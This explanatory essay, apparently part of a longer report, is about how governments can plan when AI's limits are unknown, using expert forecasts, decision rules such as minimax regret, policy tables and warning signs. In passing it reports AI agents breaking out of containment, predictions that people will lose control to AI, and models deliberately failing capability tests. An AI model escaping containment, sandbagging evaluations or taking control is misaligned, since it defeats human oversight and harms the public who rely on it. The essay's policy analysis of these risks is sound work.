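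He is also confident that evaluation and creativity will resist automation, because neither has a clear test of success, though he calls his ideas about creativity hypotheses. In July he gave the example that language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections between distant fields that mark great discoveries. By October, OpenAI's model had applied one of Roman Sauer's tricks to two seemingly unrelated problems, which weakens that example. Those results came from mathematics, where a model can train on checked answers, so his argument may still hold for work that nobody can check.

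Some of Narayanan's arguments for human expertise don't depend on AI's limits. For instance, he would oppose automating peer review even if AI reviewed papers better than people do, because researchers would be handing AI systems control over the direction of their field. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for things they haven't mastered and then lose what little skill they had. His own rule is to learn a task before automating it, which is easier for a researcher with a secure job than for a junior employee on a tight deadline.

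### Credit in mathematics

Mathematicians are already arguing about what their work should be now that AI proves theorems. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

The dispute matters partly because universities use authorship to decide whom to hire. If a young mathematician's paper contains a proof that AI found, a hiring committee can't easily tell what the candidate contributed. Reserving credit for humans doesn't solve this, and could make it worse by rewarding whoever had the best access to a model.

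Authorship also shows who is responsible for a mistake. A company can withdraw a faulty paper, as OpenAI did with three of its October proofs, but a model can't lose its reputation or its job. Lean removes most of the risk of a faulty argument, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean will also certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

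Narayanan predicts that science will need specialists who extract human understanding from AI solutions. In mathematics, they might simplify and explain proofs, which is work the Fields medallists want to protect. AI may well become better than people at this too. Universities could still employ people who understand the proofs, but they would have to pay for the understanding itself, whereas they now pay mostly for theorems and teaching.

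## How to plan when the limits of AI are unknown

A student who starts medical school next year may not qualify as a specialist until about 2039. Governments and universities have to plan that far ahead without knowing whether AI will have stalled near human level by then or gone far beyond it. They can't wait for experts to agree, because expert forecasts differ by decades.

### How far forecasts differ

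The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of AGI from April and May. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it comes, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

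The survey closed before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, which changed some people's minds. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main argument is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at. Developers mostly want to know whether a change improves training, and they can test that without a theory of why it works, though the tests use scarce computing power.

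Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, is an interview with two researchers who disagree about the next few years. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

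*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the views of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. Among staff, 91% think AI is likely to make a Nobel-level discovery before the end of 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. Part of this second gap may come from differences in their jobs, since many of Anthropic's staff write code. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that when the researchers put the answers into an economic model, the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%.

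Staff and the public seem to agree about economics. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. They disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Staff see more of the technology, but they also chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress.

### Why a median date is a poor guide

A river that floods one year in ten doesn't flood in the median year, so a town council that planned for the median year would never build a flood wall.

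The panel's median of 2050 has the same defect. Combining its 80% chance of AGI this century with the conditional forecasts gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050 and a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. A pension reform timed for 2050 would be more than a decade late if AGI arrived by 2039, and might be unnecessary if it didn't arrive this century.

The possible outcomes also differ in kind. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an impact like electricity's, 24% to one like agriculture's and 11% to one like the rise of humans, which leaves about 30% for smaller impacts. The average forecast is close to electricity's impact, but planning for that wouldn't prepare anyone for an impact like the rise of humans.

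Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability can change faster than plans can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, that median date was 2047, but the researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers need time to adopt machines, but 69 years seems too long for that to be the whole explanation.

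Individual forecasters also change their minds. Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, and *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2026 he and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates earlier again. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a ministry can't redesign its schools each time the forecasts change.

Forecasters have a mixed record on AI, and cautious ones have made some large errors. Williams recalls that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so by that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the pace of progress, though by less. In a survey in April and May, it expected the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time to grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by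 the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### Choosing a plan

A planner can use uncertain forecasts by comparing the expected benefit of preparing with its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a government can spend $2 billion preparing for AI that goes far beyond human ability, and that this averts a loss of $50 billion if there is no ceiling near human level. If p is the probability that there is no such ceiling, the expected benefit is $50 billion times p, which exceeds the cost whenever p is above 4%. If we treat Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% as values of p, the government should prepare on either estimate.

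Preparing can also do harm if AI does stop near human level. Hospitals that had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists would now be desperately short of them. Call this extra cost c. Preparing then pays only if

p > (2 + c) / (50 + c).

| Extra cost of preparing if a ceiling exists | Preparing pays if the chance of no ceiling exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 10 | 20% |
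| 46 | 50% |

Disagreements about probability therefore matter only for some decisions. Erdil and Kokotajlo should both prepare if the extra cost is well below 10, but only Kokotajlo should if it is between 10 and 46.

Planners who don't trust any value of p can use minimax regret, a rule that needs no probabilities. A plan's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best plan for the situation that actually occurs, and planners using the rule choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. With an extra cost of 10, someone who prepares and then meets a ceiling has spent 12 for nothing, a regret of 12. Someone who does nothing and then finds there is no ceiling loses 50 instead of 2, a regret of 48. A planner using this rule would therefore prepare.

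Minimax regret is less neutral than it looks, because with two plans and two possible situations it always gives the same answer as the expected-value rule with a probability of 50%. Here it would favour preparing until the extra cost reached 46, and Erdil might reasonably think that this gives far too much weight to the possibility of superintelligence.

The government could also build the means to respond now but wait for warning signs before doing anything disruptive. This third plan costs 1 if a ceiling exists. If there is no ceiling, it costs 10 in total because the response starts late.

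| Plan | Cost if no ceiling | Cost if ceiling | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 48 |
| Prepare fully now | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Build now, act on warnings | 10 | 1 | 8 |

The third plan is robust, meaning that it does tolerably well in both situations, though it is never the best in hindsight. It has the smallest maximum regret. It also has the lowest expected cost for any p between about 2% and 58%, so Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support it even though their forecasts differ.

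This depends on the warning coming in time. If it doesn't, the third plan's loss is 51 when there is no ceiling. The more likely someone thinks runaway progress is, the surer they need to be of a timely warning before choosing to wait. At p = 20%, waiting for warnings beats preparing fully if the chance of a timely warning is above 12%, but at p = 50% that chance has to be above 93%.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

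Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why no calculation can settle which decision rule to use. A decision-maker first lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world and the value of each action in each state. The decision-maker then discards any action that is never better than some other action and is worse in at least one state. Nearly everyone accepts that step, but the remaining actions are each better in some states and worse in others, and no rule for choosing among them is best in every state.

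They think the intelligent part of a decision is drawing up a realistic list of possible states of the world. A planner who leaves out possibilities without good evidence, such as by considering only superintelligence by 2030 or only a ceiling at human level, shows what they call "incredible certitude". Keeping every conceivable possibility on the list is also a mistake, because it ignores what people have learned. A planner would be doing this if, after the proofs of 2026, they still allowed for the possibility that AI can't prove theorems mathematicians had failed to prove.

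Dominitz and Manski's method for handling missing data also shows how little tests reveal about AI's limits. Suppose developers can score 60% of the tasks in an occupation, and AI does 90% of those acceptably. It then does 54% of all the tasks acceptably if it fails every unscored one, and 94% if it succeeds at them all. Scoring more tasks of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range. The claim that AI can do 90% of the job assumes that the unscored tasks resemble the scored ones, and Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work suggest that they don't. A weaker assumption is more believable and still narrows the range. If AI does between 30% and 90% of the unscored tasks acceptably, it does between 66% and 90% of the whole job.

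The two economists see no sign that present machine learning will beat people at choosing assumptions to fill gaps in the data, but they call it foolhardy to say that no form of AI ever will. People face the same limit, though a machine might collect the missing data faster.

Climate policymakers also have to plan without knowing which model is right, because there is only one climate history and several models fit it reasonably well. In 2021 Manski and colleagues proposed using the leading climate models together instead of choosing one. Their method, minimax regret, selects the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy under each model. Economists could treat rival models of AI progress the same way.

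### Scenarios and reassessment

In an April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, recommend that governments treat forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. The planners prepare for the war because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting to agree on its probability. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it.

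They also recommend that decision-makers build the capacity to adapt, with explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions too, because a minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance.

Their remaining five recommendations are about getting better evidence:

- Fund a wider range of forecasting methods, including work by historians and cognitive scientists.
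- Pay independent teams to attack the most influential models of AI progress.
- Keep developing new tests of AI outside the companies, since models soon master the old ones.
- Monitor progress continuously, because an annual review may come too late.
- Have AI companies measure how much of their own research AI does.

The review asks for clear triggers but later warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. Planners can follow both pieces of advice if a trigger requires them to reconsider the plan but leaves the response open. Such triggers are easier to agree on in advance, but also easier to ignore.

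Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of their preparations wouldn't be finished in time if the shortest forecasts are right. They take this as a reason to start immediately with whatever can be done fastest.

### Resilience or early preparation

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, object to basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare such probabilities with astronomers' estimate in early 2025 that an asteroid had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers had a precise model, and further measurements settled the question. Estimates of AI risk are based on neither a comparable model nor a record of similar events, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. It may even be uncertain whether a policy would raise or lower the risk.

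This is a good objection to precise calculations, but a planner doesn't always need precision. If the threshold for acting is 4%, the decision is the same whether the true chance is 10% or 50%. Their objection is stronger against expensive or coercive measures, which are justified only at a higher probability. They also argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

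Instead of prediction, they recommend resilience, which means taking steps now that will limit the damage from whatever happens. They sort such policies into four groups:

1. Strengthening society in general, for instance by protecting a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the knowledge and institutions that good policy needs, such as technical expertise in government.
3. Direct defences that help in any future, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
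4. Spreading power over AI, for instance through competition and open models that anyone can download.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

Being ready to change course works for only some of these policies. A government that loosens its competition rules can tighten them again in a year. Openly releasing the most capable models is closer to permanent than the other policies, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

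People who expect superintelligence soon want to act earlier and more forcefully. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI systems within a couple of years. The usual argument for acting early is that too little preparation could do far more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing argument that bad rules can entrench large companies and stop useful research from starting, and that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to extremes, an argument based on possible catastrophe could justify almost any spending.

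Narayanan and Kapoor oppose measures meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licensing and export controls. They think these would be very hard to enforce, since knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread. The measures would also create single points of failure, because everyone would depend on a few companies or agencies not to make a serious mistake.

The two sides still agree on a fairly long list of policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct anyway. If AI is exceptional, slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, accepts that sceptics could be wrong and thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

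### Schools, incomes and safety rules

Sorting particular policies in this way shows which of them can go ahead before anyone knows where AI's limits are.

| Area | Pays either way | Pays mainly if AI stays near human level | Pays mainly if AI goes far beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Teaching people to use and check AI; civic education; short courses for changing career | More places in long specialist training | Fewer such places; study that isn't aimed at a job |
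| Income support | Payment systems that can grow quickly; benefits that workers keep when they change jobs | Retraining for existing vacancies | A permanent universal income |
| Safety rules | Tests before release; incident reports; government expertise | Open release of the most capable models | Strict limits on who may build or hold them |

**Education.** Korinek thinks that before AGI the most valuable skills will include knowing when AI needs human judgement, and that AGI would make most skills taught for the labour market obsolete. Citizens would still need to understand how AI was changing their society. Teaching people to check AI's work is therefore worthwhile in the near term, and civic education is worthwhile whether or not AGI arrives.

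Decisions about long specialist training are harder, because a programme is much easier to close than to rebuild. On the panel's figures, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that AGI will arrive before the medical student qualifies in 2039. That chance is far too low to justify closing medical schools, but it could justify making the early years of training more general so that students can switch. A university might review a programme if hiring of its graduates falls for several years in a row while hiring in comparable fields does not.

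Sarma and colleagues would let governments adjust income support in response to observed effects such as job losses and falling wages. They stress that the benefit systems must already be in place, because new ones take years to legislate and build. For example, a law could automatically extend unemployment benefits when the share of adults in work falls by two percentage points within a year. That share reflects people who never got hired or who stopped looking, whom the unemployment rate can miss.

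Waiting for observed effects is risky if disruption comes suddenly. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers' share of total income starts falling while wages are still rising, so it would be sensible to watch that share as an earlier signal than wages. A permanent universal income can wait until such measures change substantially, provided the payment system is ready.

**Safety rules** need an earlier trigger, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety policy to respond to demonstrated abilities and to plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Governments would need access to models before release and staff who could test them. Both would be useful even if AI stopped improving, because present models could already do harm. If a model gave real help with a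 weapon in a test, that result could trigger limits on access to that model without a general ban on others.

### Signs that should change a plan

People are bad at responding to warnings they once said they would take seriously. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues named signs that would mean it was time to panic, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. Both have now happened, and he complains that many people just say they will pay attention when the next thing happens.

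A planner can write down in advance what would change the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would undermine forecasts of slow AI progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The second sign may not be far off. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would pass 50% early in 2027. This is the company's own measure, and "leading" work may not be the same as automating it. Still, an agency that had checked only in February would have missed the change.

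Evidence about whether AI has a ceiling near human level is most useful when it is much more likely in one case than in the other. If a planner starts with a 20% chance that there is no such ceiling, then sees something three times as likely without a ceiling as with one, the chance rises to 43%. Another solved mathematics problem would now change this estimate very little, since even people who expect a ceiling in other areas expect more proofs. Stronger evidence would be AI producing research directions that experts adopted and that proved successful years later, or consistently making better strategic decisions than experienced teams.

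Planners should also write down what would count as evidence of a ceiling. Otherwise people who expect superintelligence can keep postponing the date, just as sceptics can keep asking for one more achievement. Good evidence would be that several developers used far more computing power for two or three years and their models improved little at work that people still do better. A stall at one company, or on a test that models have nearly mastered, wouldn't be enough.

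Korinek recommends watching research breakthroughs, new products, the use of AI across the economy, and financial markets. Markets are noisy, but if investors expected explosive growth, long-term interest rates would probably rise. In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI achieved certain test results. Asking beforehand makes it harder to explain a result away later.

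### A cap that people choose

In autumn 2026 some people in the industry began to discuss deliberately limiting how intelligent future AI systems may become. Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, said such a limit might be necessary. Conference rules prevented Newton from naming them. They gave few details, but a strict limit could amount to a ban on superhuman AI.

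Newton describes several possible restrictions, which would have different effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves, which would delay progress without capping it. Limits on computing power or on the number of copies would restrict how much work AI could do. A ban on releasing models above a certain level would keep them from the public, but the companies that built them could still use them. Only a limit on which systems developers may build would cap capability.

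A regulatory ceiling on AI could not be defined by a single number because AI's abilities are so uneven. Regulators would probably have to cap particular abilities, such as doing AI research or designing pathogens. They would also need tests that models couldn't deliberately fail.

Nobody can enforce a cap on AI yet. Newton points out that no company or country could impose one alone, and that the US government actively opposes the idea. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan whichever of them is right. In a summary of their discussion, Patel adds that the United States should stop antagonising China if that plan requires a global treaty.

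If AI progress stopped under a cap, planners would not know what AI could do without the cap, or whether it had also been approaching a natural limit. A cap high enough to allow useful AI might not protect many jobs, since AI can replace most workers without exceeding what people can do collectively.

People can also abandon a limit they chose. Suppose five countries have to keep an agreement, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it for ten years. The chance that all five do is 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of a breach. If a breach led to AI far beyond human ability, that 23% would still justify the preparation in the earlier example, even with an extra cost of 10.
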